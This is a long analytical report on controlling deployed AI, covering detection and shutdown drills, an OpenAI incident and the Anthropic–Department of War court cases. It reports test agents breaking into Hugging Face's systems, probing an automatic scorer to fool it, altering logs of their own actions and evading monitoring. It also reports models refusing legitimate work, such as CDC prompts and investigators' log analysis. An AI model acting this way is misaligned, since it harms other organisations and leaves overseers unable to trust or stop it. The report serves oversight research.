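One team at OpenAI knew about the message board in May, and the staff who answered the June alert worked out that agents in the hacking test were using it. But in early July, the leaders responsible for detecting and handling incidents didn't realise that the board existed or how much it mattered. OpenAI has since acknowledged that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". Anyone who claims to observe agents should therefore say who receives an alert and how the information reaches someone with the authority to stop the run.

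Luck also played a part in the discovery. The alert on 19 July concerned activity on OpenAI's own systems that had nothing to do with the break-in, but while following it up, staff found the credentials that connected the two. In its first public statement, OpenAI (2026) said that its security team had discovered the anomalous activity internally. That is true of the alert, but the company needed help confirming the connection from Hugging Face, whose own investigation had found the name of an OpenAI server.

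#### What Hugging Face could and couldn't see

Hugging Face had a detailed view of what happened inside its own systems. It used AI to analyse a log of more than 17,000 events, work out the order of the attack and find which credentials the intruders had touched. Commercial models refused to process the attack data because their safeguards couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, and ran it on its own machines, so it also didn't have to send the stolen credentials outside the company. The privacy that limits a developer's view of its customers helped the victim of an attack here.

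None of this revealed who was behind the intrusion. Hugging Face wrongly suggested that the agents ran either on a commercial model with its safeguards bypassed or on an unrestricted open-weight model. It was still able to close the weaknesses, replace the credentials and shut the intruders out. But on 19 July, after Hugging Face had announced the intrusion, agents in further tests were still gaining new powers inside OpenAI's network.

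#### How far to trust the records

Investigators found it harder to learn why the agents had acted. OpenAI first said that the agents broke into Hugging Face to get the answers to the test. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concluded instead that the agents could already produce answers and were mainly trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it. Three researchers from METR, which evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent a total of six days at OpenAI's offices and had about 1,300 transcripts of agents' reasoning, mostly from 7 to 13 July.

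Some agents had also tried to alter the records of their own actions. A reviewer should therefore check whether a model can change the logs its developer would use to judge it. The outside investigators also faced limits, because OpenAI chose the period they studied and could redact their report. METR says OpenAI removed nothing important to the report's conclusions, except where the report notes otherwise.

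OpenAI has since expanded its automatic monitoring of agents' reasoning. It says the new system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. That is plausible, but OpenAI was judging a case it had already studied, and the result doesn't show how the system would handle agents that hide their reasoning. OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting something worrying. For the most serious alerts, staff should pause the activity if they can't rule out danger within another 30 minutes. If both steps take the full time, an agent could keep working for an hour after detection.

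### Seeing and stopping are separate powers

A party can see harm without being able to stop it. The developer of an open-weight model may recognise its model in a news report about a fraud but have no way to reach the copy that was used. A developer that finds its watermark in a stolen model is in the same position.

A party can also stop a model without seeing what it does. A host can cut the power to its servers without reading any prompts, and Hugging Face shut out agents that it couldn't identify. Stopping a model this way is often good enough in an emergency, but it tends to be late or, like the withdrawal of Fable 5, too broad.

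When one party sees the use and another can stop it, a safety argument has to cover how the first will alert the second and how long that will take. OpenAI and Hugging Face were already in contact on 17 July but took another three days to see the connection.

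## Checking who can change the model: the dispute over Claude on military networks

A developer that cannot see or stop a copy of its model has still shaped how that copy behaves, because it trained the weights. In 2026, two US courts differed widely on how much this control through training mattered in the dispute between Anthropic and the Department of War over Claude.

### How a deployed model changes

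To change a deployed model itself, and not just the software that serves it, someone has to load different weights. A developer can often fix a fault in ordinary software with a patch of a few lines, which the customer's engineers can read before they install it. A model has no readable line that contains the fault, so the developer has to train the model further, or train a new one, and then deliver the resulting weights. These may fix the original fault but introduce another, and the customer can't tell from the file what has changed, so it has to test how the new model behaves.

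A reviewer should therefore ask who can train a replacement for a particular copy, who must approve it, and who can refuse it.

| Where the copy runs | Who can train a replacement | Who must approve it | Who can refuse it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's own service | The developer | The developer | Nobody outside the company, though customers can leave |
| Commercial cloud run by the host | The developer | The developer and the cloud company | The cloud company |
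| Claude on the US military's systems | Anthropic | The Department of War, after testing | The Department |
| Open weights | Anyone with the skills and machines | Whoever runs the copy | Whoever runs the copy |

A party that claims to control a model through training should be able to say which behavior a past correction was meant to change, how long the training took, and when the last copy of the old version stopped running. That last date is easy to leave out, but a developer might retrain its model in a week and then wait months for a customer to install the new version.

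Training is also imprecise. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) recounts that the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) used the ordinary commercial version of Claude in 2025, and that the model refused some of the agency's prompts. Nothing in the court record suggests that the CDC blamed the refusals on malice or even carelessness by Anthropic. Anthropic worked with its partners and the government to make the model usable for the agency's work. The incident later became evidence in both courts.

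### What the Department feared

US defense and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. In March 2025 the Department began using Claude Gov, a set of models for national security work, through Anthropic's partners' platforms. The terms of use allowed analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive hacking. They prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a model could pick a target and launch a strike by itself.

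In fall 2025 the Department asked Anthropic to replace all its restrictions with a clause that allowed "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept those two. Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February 2026 to agree. That afternoon President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth announced that the Department would designate the company a supply chain risk and that no military contractor could do any business with it. According to the *Anthropic vs DoW preliminary injunction ruling*, the government had never given an American company the supply chain risk label.

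Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, gave the reasons afterwards in a four-page memo dated 2 March. Michael, who was also negotiating the contract with Anthropic, wrote that the company could disable Claude or alter its behavior "in the middle of ongoing warfighting operations" if it felt that the Department had crossed its red lines. He warned that Claude might also "drift" and get worse as Anthropic introduced new data. He wrote that the Department would be operating "a black box controlled by a hostile party", possibly with hidden biases or backdoors.

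The memo treats several kinds of control as one. Anthropic would need physical or infrastructural control of the military's copies to disable Claude during an operation, but it would only need to train and deliver the model to hide a bias in the weights. Michael didn't explain how Anthropic could do any of these things.

### What Anthropic could reach

Anthropic answered with declarations from its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, and its head of public sector, Thiyagu Ramasamy. They described how a version of Claude gets into military use:

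1. Anthropic trains the model and provides it to the Department or one of its main contractors.
2. Cloud companies and the Department test its security. They also give it prompts that imitate real tasks and compare its behavior with set baselines and with people's answers.
3. Anthropic responds to feedback but doesn't run or supervise these tests.
4. If the model passes, the Department approves it for use, and it completely replaces the old one.

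According to the declarations, once a copy is in place, Anthropic can't "access, alter, or shut down" it or see the Department's prompts. The copy is static, so it can't degrade on its own. This answers Michael's point about drift, since new data at Anthropic doesn't affect weights the Department already has.

Anthropic protects its commercial models in three ways, which work differently or not at all on Claude Gov.

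| Protection | On commercial Claude | On Claude Gov |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Shapes which tasks the model will do and how | Does the same, without any further contact with Anthropic |
| Real-time safeguards | Detect harmful use and sometimes intervene | Record risk scores that Anthropic can't see, and can't intervene |
| Usage policy | Prohibits certain uses by contract | Prohibits fewer uses by contract, and Anthropic has no technical means of enforcing it |

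The government offered no evidence against any of this, and its account of the risk changed. On 17 March Michael declared it "reasonably likely" that Anthropic's leaders would alter Claude or shut it off before or during an operation. A week later he filed a second declaration that dropped the claim and discussed only the risk from new versions. By the summer the Department's lawyers wrote that real-time access "is not DoW's true concern". They now feared "model poisoning", meaning that Anthropic might secretly train a fault into a later version.

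A safety argument that cites this evidence should state how strong it is. Anthropic's account is undisputed in court, meaning that the Department didn't contest it with evidence. That is good reason to believe it, because the Department runs or supervises the systems, had begun auditing them for intrusions, and would have gained a lot by finding a backdoor. But no independent engineer inspected the networks for the court. The evidence also covers only Anthropic's own abilities. Partner companies provide the platforms, so a reviewer would also want to know whether one of them could cut off the Department, and whether it would do so if Anthropic asked.

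### Judge Lin's ruling

Hegseth had designated Anthropic under two statutes, and Anthropic filed a separate case against each designation on 9 March. One case went before Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco. The other could go only to the federal appeals court in Washington, known as the D.C. Circuit.

Lin's case concerned 10 U.S.C. § 3252. Lawfare, a publication on national security law, explains that Congress passed this law after a foreign intelligence service got into classified military networks with malware on a USB drive. The statute covers the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage a national security system, maliciously introduce an unwanted function, or "otherwise subvert" it.

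On 27 August Lin ruled for Anthropic on almost every claim. She found that Anthropic "undisputedly lacks" any backdoor access to deployed copies, and that the Department had conceded its fear of interference during an operation was unfounded. She read the statute as "directed at covert acts or hacks, not overt, public positions regarding contract terms". Anthropic had stated its restrictions openly for two years, during which the Department gave it a top-secret facility clearance and an agreement worth up to $200 million.

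Lin also rejected the remaining fear, that Anthropic might plant a fault in a future version. The Department tests every model before using it, and it had offered no evidence that the tests would miss such a fault. It also decides when to install a new version, so it could hold back a suspect model. Many other suppliers of military software could also try to plant a fault in an update, and the government conceded that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than any other "black box" model. Lin concluded that Anthropic differed only in having asked questions and criticised the Department in public.

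Her reasoning about the tests is stronger as law than as engineering. The Department had to support its fear with evidence and didn't. But a test can reveal only the behavior that its prompts bring out. If a developer trained a model to give wrong answers whenever a prompt mentioned a certain village, tests that left out the village would miss the fault. A safety argument can cite the ruling as evidence that the Department tests new models and can refuse them, but not that its tests would catch a deliberate fault.

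Lin also doubted that the Department believed its own case. On 4 March, the day after the designation, Michael emailed Anthropic about the draft contract, saying "I think we are very close here". Agencies later discussed using Mythos, Anthropic's model for finding software weaknesses, in sensitive work. Lin held that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its speech, and had not given it a fair chance to respond before acting. The Department had also skipped steps required by the statute and its own rules, such as explaining to Congress which milder measures it had considered.

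Her ruling did not oblige the Department to use Claude. It could still end its contracts with Anthropic by ordinary lawful means.

### The D.C. Circuit's ruling

The appeals court, however, refused in April to suspend the other designation while the case was under way. Hegseth had made that designation under 41 U.S.C. § 4713. The judges weighed "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judicial interference in how the military obtains AI during a war, as quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation*.

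At the hearing on 19 May, two of the three judges focused on how hard it is to predict a model's behavior. Judge Neomi Rao said, "This is a fundamental black box," according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Judge Gregory Katsas worried that Claude "might not work in ways the government wants it to work".

Katsas wrote the majority opinion of 25 September, which Rao joined. In the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), he found "ample support" for the Department's conclusion that continuing to build Claude into its systems posed a risk under the statute. The summary of the decision doesn't rely on Anthropic being able to reach deployed copies. It relies on training:

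- Anthropic "encodes restrictions into Claude", as the company admits, to prevent tasks it doesn't want the model to perform.
- These restrictions had stopped Claude from doing what government users asked "on more than one occasion".
- A dispute over whether the contract allowed Claude's use in an overseas operation had left the Department unsure that the model "would perform as needed and intended".

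According to Katsas, Anthropic has trained Claude not to help make biological, chemical, nuclear or radiological weapons. It also trains the model on a written set of principles that it calls a constitution. Kaplan had told the court that these principles include respect for "individual privacy and political freedom". A model trained on them might not readily carry out a surveillance task, even if nobody at Anthropic knew about the request.

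The same reasoning applies to later versions. Anyone who wants a better Claude has to take the next one from Anthropic, with whatever restrictions Anthropic has trained into it. The Department can reject that version, but it can't train a different one itself without the means and permission to retrain the weights.

#### Why motive didn't matter

Section 4713 is broader than the statute in Lin's case. It covers the risk that "any person", not only an adversary, may sabotage a product, maliciously introduce an unwanted function, extract data or "otherwise manipulate" the product so as to deny or disrupt its use. Anthropic argued that Congress had hostile states and similar actors in mind.

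The majority disagreed. It took "manipulate" to mean skilfully arranging, operating or controlling something, and "deny" to mean declining to allow it. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) quotes the opinion as depending on "*what* Anthropic does, not *why* Anthropic does it". CCIA is a trade association of technology companies that had supported Anthropic in the case, but it quotes both sides of the court at length.

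On this reading, a developer that trains its model to refuse a task may be manipulating the product and denying its use, even if its reasons are good and public. The definition would seem to cover every AI developer, since they all train their models to refuse some things. The statute still leaves the Department to decide whether a particular supplier's restrictions justify excluding that supplier.

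#### Judge Henderson's dissent

The third judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, dissented on the meaning of the statute. She concluded from the same text and the law's history that Congress was targeting "nefarious actors" who commit "intentionally subversive acts, carried out through deceptive means". A supplier that states its terms in a contract is neither subversive nor deceptive. She objected that the majority's definition treats a contractor as certain to manipulate, not just as a risk, as soon as it is willing and able to enforce limits that the Department finds too strict.

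Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, a summary in an online database of lawsuits, says Henderson argued that Anthropic did meet the definition of a supply chain risk. CCIA quotes her arguing the opposite, so the summary is probably missing a "not".

#### The petition for a rehearing

On 13 October Anthropic asked the court's full bench of judges to rehear the case (a rehearing en banc). It argued that the decision exposes American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, adds that the majority relied on a dictionary for key parts of its ruling, although Congress's own words describe the threats Congress had in mind.

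The petition was still pending in mid-November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicts that the full court will probably take the case because it has reversed rulings that favoured the government in three major cases since 2018, though three cases are weak evidence for a forecast. Until the court acts, the designation under § 4713 stands, and anyone who cites the ruling in a safety argument should note that it may not last.

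### One set of facts under two statutes

People could easily cite either ruling for more than it supports. The factual question of what Anthropic can do to Claude on the Department's systems is separate from the legal questions of whether those abilities fall under two differently worded statutes and whether the government treated the company fairly.

| Question | Judge Lin | D.C. Circuit majority |
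|---|---|---|
| Whose acts does the statute cover? | An adversary's | Any person's |
| Does motive matter? | Yes, the acts must be hostile and covert | No |
| Can Anthropic reach deployed copies? | No, and this undermines the Department's main fear | Not a ground in the court's summary of its decision |
| What do Claude's refusals show? | A problem with the commercial model at the CDC, which Anthropic helped resolve | That Anthropic's restrictions can stop government work |
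| What does the question about the overseas operation show? | Little, since Anthropic took no action and told the Department it had no objection | That the Department couldn't be sure Claude would perform |
| Why did the Department act? | To punish Anthropic's public criticism | Because Anthropic refused an essential contract term |
| Was the process fair? | No, Anthropic had no chance to respond first | Yes, it got prompt notice and a chance to respond |

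The two courts disagree about the government's motives and the fairness of its process, but not about whether Anthropic can reach deployed copies of Claude. Lin treated the lack of access as nearly decisive because the statute before her concerns sabotage, and a company that can't access running copies can't sabotage an operation in progress. The majority looked at what Anthropic had built into Claude before delivery, which has the same effect whether or not Anthropic has access afterwards.

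It would therefore be wrong to cite the D.C. Circuit's ruling as proof that Anthropic could switch off Claude in the field, or to conclude from Lin's ruling that Anthropic has no control over the military's Claude. It is more accurate to say that Anthropic decided how this version was trained and can train and offer another, but cannot observe, restrict, shut down or change the copies that the Department has installed.

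The ban on mass surveillance and lethal autonomous warfare is a contract term, and Lin found that Anthropic can't enforce it by technical means. Claude Gov might still refuse such tasks because of its training, but that hasn't been settled. The CDC refusals are weak evidence about Claude Gov because they came from the commercial model. The Department could settle the question by giving Claude Gov a range of tasks from the disputed areas and recording which ones it refuses. The results would be better evidence about the operational risk than any of the parties' arguments about the contract.

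### The objection to a vendor's veto

When Hegseth announced the designation, he accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". The serious argument behind this is that officials answer to the President and the public for how the country fights, and a software company doesn't. The America First Policy Institute, a think tank that filed the only outside brief supporting the government in the D.C. Circuit, argued that decisions about the conduct of war must stay with those officials. The institute's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* adds that a vendor able to withhold, alter or set conditions on critical technology creates an operational risk even if it doesn't intend sabotage. For a commander, a tool that refuses a task halfway through a mission is a problem whatever its maker intended.

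Michael also complained about a meeting in December 2025 at which, he said, Anthropic's leaders told the Department it would have to call the company in real time for permission to make an exception to a red line. His memo called this an "approval role in the operational decision chain". He also objected that an Anthropic executive had questioned Claude's use in a military operation that the existing contract clearly allowed.

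Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, accepted that the Department, and not private companies, makes military decisions. He said that Anthropic had never objected to a particular operation or tried to limit the use of its technology case by case. The company wanted two general limits that both sides could read in advance. It gave a practical reason for each:

- Claude couldn't yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably, and a mistake could have grave consequences.
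- AI makes kinds of surveillance possible that existing law didn't anticipate, and Claude might collect more about Americans than its user intended.

Amodei told Michael that these limits came from knowing how the models behave and fail, not from "second-guessing" the Department's expertise in running operations. The company also defended the limits on moral grounds, saying that giving them up would betray the purpose for which its founders had started it. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Department move to another supplier if it couldn't accept the limits.

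Regarding the phone call, Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any part in operations beyond its usage policy. The call would have loosened a ban by allowing exceptions to it. Michael still has a point, because a company that grants exceptions by phone has to judge the particular operation, whereas a general ban applies equally to every operation. Anthropic would have had a better answer to the charge of a veto if it had offered a fixed ban, or exceptions that the Department could approve itself under agreed criteria.

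The word "veto" fits some of Anthropic's powers better than others. The company couldn't halt an operation, because it couldn't reach the copies or see what they were doing. It could decline to supply the next version. It could also train a model to refuse certain tasks, and that refusal would take effect during an operation, with no one available to reconsider it. This power is closest to what Hegseth described, and changing suppliers wouldn't remove it. A supplier that agrees to "all lawful uses" gives up its contractual bans, but its model may still refuse lawful tasks because of its training. To address such refusals, the Department would have to test each model for them, require suppliers to disclose the ones they know about, or train a model itself.

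The Department could also have avoided the problem by buying from another supplier, which Lin stressed it was free to do without labeling Anthropic a threat. The Department replied that ordinary purchasing rules don't cover Anthropic when it is a subcontractor whose model may be built into another company's product. Lin noted that Michael never mentioned this concern in his memo, and that the ordinary rules appear to cover subcontractors too.

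### No remote sabotage, and no remote repair

Anthropic's best defense was that it can't change the military's copies of Claude or shut them off to thwart an operation. But then a safety argument can't rely on Anthropic to shut those copies off if the model turns out to be dangerous.

Suppose Anthropic discovers that Claude Gov sometimes confuses two villages with similar names when it summarises reports. Anthropic could switch its own service to an older version the same day, but on the Department's systems it can only send a warning. It can't look at the prompts there to find out whether the error has already affected anyone. It can train a corrected version, but the Department and the cloud companies then have to test it. If training takes one week, testing three and installation two, the faulty model could remain in use for six weeks unless the Department stops using it or accepts an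 older one.

These figures are invented, but one real figure gives an idea of the scale. On 5 March the Department's chief information officer ordered its branches to remove Anthropic's products from all systems and networks within 180 days. That deadline was for an orderly phase-out, and an emergency removal would presumably be faster. Still, it suggests that Claude was in so many places that the Department expected removal to take a long time, even with full authority over its own systems.

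The Department's right to test and refuse each version is its main protection against a poisoned model, but it also delays every genuine repair. The Department could shorten the delay by agreeing in advance on a quicker set of tests for urgent corrections, but a malicious developer could then label a poisoned version urgent. Keeping an older, already tested version ready to install would be safer, provided it doesn't have the same fault.

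Anthropic also couldn't solve the problem by building a remote channel for emergencies. The channel would let Anthropic stop a dangerous model, but it would also let Anthropic, or anyone who broke into its systems, interfere with an operation. Under its cloud-only agreement with OpenAI, the Department accepts more dependence on the company, since OpenAI still runs the filters. Only the Department or the companies that run its platforms can have the power to stop the copies that Anthropic can't reach, so a safety argument for those copies has to rest on those organizations' procedures.

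The developer can regain some ability to make changes if the customer lets the developer's staff in. In June 2026 Anthropic had about half a dozen engineers at the Department's National Security Agency. *It Sure Seems Like Pete Hegseth Is Losing His War Against Anthropic* (Novak, 2026) cites a Financial Times report that they were at least customising models for particular uses. If such engineers can load new weights or change the software around the model, they could repair a fault without waiting for Anthropic to deliver a new version from outside. They could also introduce a fault, so the agency would need to supervise their changes. For any site with developer staff, a reviewer should ask what they can change, who checks their work, and whether the old claim that the developer has no access is still true.

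## Testing a shutdown before relying on it

A written procedure for stopping a model is evidence only of what people intend to do. To find out whether it works, someone has to carry it out, time it and look for copies still running.

According to *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), anyone who says "we can just switch it off" assumes that people will identify the danger in time, they can reach the components causing it, and stopping those components won't create a greater hazard. The paper accepts that all three assumptions can hold, particularly for a system with clear boundaries and well-tested procedures. A drill can check whether they hold for a particular deployment.

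### How long a stop takes

The time to stop has four parts:

- Detection lasts from the first harmful action until someone on duty reads an alert.
- Decision lasts from then until a person with authority orders the stop.
- Execution lasts until the copies that staff know about have stopped.
- Spread lasts until every other copy has stopped too.

Suppose a shop's AI agents together take 50 actions a minute, and a faulty update makes them issue wrong refunds. Staff take 30 minutes to detect the problem, 90 to decide on a shutdown and 10 to carry it out.

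| Part | Minutes | Actions taken meanwhile |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | 30 | 1,500 |
| Decision | 90 | 4,500 |
| Execution | 10 | 500 |
| Total | 130 | 6,500 |

Some of the 6,500 actions may be harmless, so this is an upper limit on the number of harmful actions in the period. But if 5% of the actions run on a host that the stop doesn't reach, 2.5 actions a minute continue, or 3,600 a day. Within two days, that host runs more actions than all the agents took during the 130 minutes.

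At this shop, shutting the model down instantly once the decision is made would prevent only 500 actions, whereas reaching that decision in 15 minutes would prevent 3,750.

Carlucci and colleagues propose a safety constraint requiring that overseers be able to detect and stop any safety-relevant action faster than the system can carry it out. If they can't, the company should slow the system down or hold back its outputs. If the first alert automatically slowed the shop's agents to 5 actions a minute, they would take 2,000 actions before the stop instead of 6,500.

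Holding back outputs can work even better. Perez suggests that the law could require a delay between an instruction and its irreversible effect, for example by holding a transfer before it settles. If the shop held every refund for three hours, staff could cancel even the first wrong one, as long as the stop also applied to queued refunds. Honest customers would have to wait three hours for their money. Perez would make exceptions where the delay itself is dangerous.

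A reviewer should also ask when the developer starts counting detection time. The thirty-minute monitoring delay that Carlucci and colleagues question is counted from the end of an interaction. Some agents work alone for a whole day, and if the delay is counted from the end of such a session, a developer who says "we detect problems within 30 minutes" could detect a problem more than 24 hours after the first harmful action.

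### Measuring each part in a drill

To measure detection, a test team can have an agent do something harmless that should raise an alarm, such as opening a decoy file that no real task needs. The team records when the agent does this and doesn't warn the staff on duty. If no alert arrives, the team can end the drill there, because a fast shutdown switch doesn't help staff who don't know they need to use it.

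When testing the decision to shut down, the team should seek approval from the people named in the control claim, at an hour when some of them are asleep. Many organisations rehearse emergencies by talking them through around a table. That can reveal disagreements about who is in charge, but it is little help in estimating how long a decision would take, since everyone is already in the room.

To measure execution, staff have to stop deployed copies of the model with the tools they would use in an emergency. A developer that doesn't want to interrupt its whole service can stop one region when few people are using it, though the result then covers only that region.

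Spread is the hardest part to measure because staff may not know about the copies they missed. Someone outside the response team should look for them by sending requests through every route customers use, much as Willison's script did when Anthropic withdrew Fable 5. Network traffic and cloud bills can reveal machines that aren't on anyone's list. The same person should check whether other software is still carrying out instructions the model issued before it stopped.

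One drill isn't enough to show how long staff take to decide on a shutdown. Suppose a team runs five drills and the decision takes 20, 25, 30, 40 and 240 minutes. The average is 71 minutes, but a claim that staff decide "within 71 minutes" would have been false in one of the five drills. The team should report the slowest time and find out why that decision took so long.

#### Whether people use the switch

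Rehearsal may improve the decision to shut a system down more than new equipment would. After the fatal escalator accident near Boston in February 2026, the transit authority ran a campaign reminding people to use the stop button. Perez notes that the same escalator trapped a second rider in July, and someone pressed the button within about two minutes, compared with more than twenty in February. Two accidents are too few to prove that the campaign made the difference, but the result is encouraging.

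Professionals also fail to use a stop they know about. Airlines require pilots to abandon a landing if the approach is unstable, yet Perez cites a finding that they do so in only about 3% of unstable approaches. A drill should therefore record each time staff see a valid alert and let the work continue, as OpenAI's on-call staff did two weeks before the Hugging Face break-in. Carlucci and colleagues suggest that staff might do this because they assume another team is dealing with the problem, fear the personal consequences of stopping valuable work, or have seen too many false alarms.

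#### When a result expires

Drill results go out of date. Carlucci and colleagues point out that switching to a new model can change behavior overnight while the monitoring is still tuned to the old one. Staff also gradually grant exceptions to permissions and remove alerts that have never caught anything. Each change may be sensible, but together they weaken several safeguards. Developers should repeat the drill after every change of model and at regular intervals in between.

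The paper also recommends that auditors regularly receive figures such as the time from alert to intervention. Because exact figures could help an attacker, it proposes publishing only aggregate or redacted ones and giving auditors the rest in confidence.

### What happened in 1,213 incidents

Drills show what one organisation can do when it tests itself. Perez studied real cases in the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of reported harms and near harms.

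Perez used the database as it stood in May 2026 and set aside 80 incidents to develop the questions. Two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, independently classified the other 1,400. Perez then excluded 187 in which AI was only incidental to the harm, leaving 1,213. For each of these, the models recorded what had stopped the system, if anything, and whether a stop would have been feasible. If a stop was possible but missing, Perez also classified the missing element as technical or legal. Perez settled most disagreements between the models by rules fixed in advance.

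Nothing stopped the system in 972 incidents, or 80%. This count uses a strict definition of a stop. In 2016, for example, a security robot at a California shopping mall collided with a small child and resumed its patrol. The mall withdrew its robots within days, but Perez does not count this as a stop because the harm was already complete.

Only 32 of the 241 stops came from a technical cutoff inside the system. In the rest, a company withdrew its product, a regulator or court intervened, or a platform or cloud provider cut the system off.

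In 340 of the 972 incidents in which no stop occurred, a stop was available but nobody used it. In the other 632, a stop was possible but something needed for it was missing. Perez calls this gap legal or institutional if the technical means existed but nobody had the authority to use them or to make someone else use them.

| Incidents with a possible but missing stop | Number | Gap was legal or institutional | Gap was technical |
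|---|---|---|---|
| All | 632 | 80% | 20% |
| Economic harm | 139 | 92% | 8% |
| Societal harm | 143 | 90% | 10% |
| Informational harm | 286 | 83% | 17% |
| Physical harm | 64 | 20% | 80% |
| Agentic systems, any harm | 35 | 14% | 86% |

Agentic systems, which pursue a goal over several steps with little human supervision, were stopped in 32% of their incidents, compared with 18% for other systems.

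The 80% is not the chance that a shutdown will fail, because the database collects things that went wrong, and people are less likely to report a stop that quietly prevented harm. The database also contains many deepfakes and similar fabrications, which nobody can stop the way they stop a server. Perez classed these as legal gaps, reasoning that the main things missing were a legal duty and a remedy that works across borders, but acknowledges that a reader could reasonably class many of them as technical, which would reduce the legal share.

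The classifications are also uncertain. The models agreed on what had stopped the system in about 80% of incidents, but they agreed on whether a stop was feasible in only about 60%. Perez rechecked 24 incidents on which both models had agreed, chosen mainly because they were difficult or serious, and found that five needed correcting.

The figures for physical harm and agentic systems are based on few cases and come from an extra analysis that Perez hadn't registered in advance. Of the 30 agentic cases with a technical gap, 15 involved vehicles, eight involved robots and six involved software agents. Six cases are too few for a company to judge what its own software agents are likely to lack.

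The 340 unused stops may be the most useful finding for someone writing a safety argument. The exact number is doubtful because it was difficult to distinguish an unused stop from a missing one, but the finding is still good evidence that having a stop doesn't mean people will use it.

### Commands that miss their target

*AI Kill Switches*, by Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, compares an AI kill switch with the emergency shutdown systems at refineries and chemical plants. In a typical plant, sensors detect a dangerous condition and controllers close valves in a planned order. Perez describes technical standards that specify what such a system must detect and how reliably it must work.

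Even these systems can fail in ways that nobody notices in normal operation. In 2017, investigators at a Saudi petrochemical plant found malware designed to reprogram the plant's safety controllers. They found it only because it had accidentally shut the plant down.

The switch for an AI agent has more ordinary ways to fail. Carlucci and colleagues worked through how a stop command could go wrong at a typical developer. They had no internal data, so their scenarios are possibilities to check and not faults they observed. A drill can test several of them:

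- Staff may stop the wrong agent because two have similar names. The drill can include a harmless lookalike.
- The agent may have moved to another machine. The test team can move it just before the stop.
- A task that the agent started may keep running after the agent has stopped. The practice agent can start one in advance.
- The agent may keep a permission that staff have withdrawn, because its software stored an access key issued earlier. The team can try the key after the stop.
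- The command may have to pass through another team. The drill can take place when that team is busy.

### Services that can't run without the model

Sometimes a shutdown switch works but people are afraid to use it. McEachran (2026), in *Preparing for an AI 'kill switch'*, warns that a shutdown could disrupt daily operations around the world and that organisations need to plan for one.

Suppose a bank uses a model to screen payments for fraud. Over two years it retires its old software and moves its human reviewers to other jobs. If the model goes wrong, the bank can still shut it down, but would then have to let every payment through unchecked or stop all payments. The bank has therefore lost most of its practical ability to shut the model down.

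Carlucci and colleagues set three constraints for this kind of problem. The constraints cover both shutdown and rollback (a return to an earlier, safe version or state).

1. A company must not let its systems become so dependent on the model that they prevent safe rollback or emergency shutdown at any point.
2. If this has happened, the company must detect it and restore both abilities before the model continues with actions that affect safety.
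3. If being unable to stop or roll back the model has already caused losses, the company must stop or isolate it by other means, such as shutting down its machines, disconnecting its network or revoking its access. It must remove the dependency before deploying the model again.

The second constraint is awkward for the bank because the model's ordinary work affects safety. Suspending that work until the bank has rebuilt its alternative to the model would cause the disruption the bank fears. So the bank has to find its dependence on the model early, for instance by running without it for an afternoon every few months and counting the payments it can still check.

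The bank's problem can count as a loss of control even if the model behaves perfectly. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) quotes the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, which defines the risk as people losing the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". The paper also explains that, in systems safety, an organisation has lost control once its system operates outside its safety limits, even if no one has been hurt yet.

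Perez proposes requiring hospitals, banks and utilities to maintain a defined minimum service during an AI interruption, enough to triage patients, authorise payments or supply water. A minimum is easier to provide than full service, and a drill can test it. The team should also check whether the people responding to the emergency rely on the same model, for example to read their logs or to find out whom to call.

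### A safe state, false alarms and restarting

An abrupt stop can itself cause harm. Cutting the power to a chemical reactor may release heat and pressure that the running process was controlling. Engineers therefore define a safe state, a condition in which the plant can stay without becoming dangerous, and plan the steps to reach it. Plants are commonly designed to move towards that state automatically if they lose power or a signal.

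An AI agent needs a safe state too. If it moves customer records by deleting each old copy before writing the new one, stopping it between the two steps loses a record. Carlucci and colleagues also warn that a stopped agent may leave files locked, so that other programs can't use them. For this agent, a safe state might mean no record is half moved, no file is locked, no instruction is waiting, and the logs are stored somewhere the agent can't change them.

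Machinery standards distinguish between cutting the power immediately and bringing the machine to a controlled stop first. An operator could give its agents both kinds of stop. In a controlled stop, the agent finishes its current step and starts no new ones, which protects the records. An immediate stop is better when each further action would do more damage than a corrupted record, or when staff no longer trust the agent to finish the step properly. The drill should test both stops and count the records that each one damages.

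If a switch is easy to use, people can easily misuse it. Washington's transit authority once chose not to publicize the stop buttons on its escalators because it feared that pranksters would press them and make riders fall. It put up prominent signs only after a rider's clothing caught in an escalator and strangled the rider.

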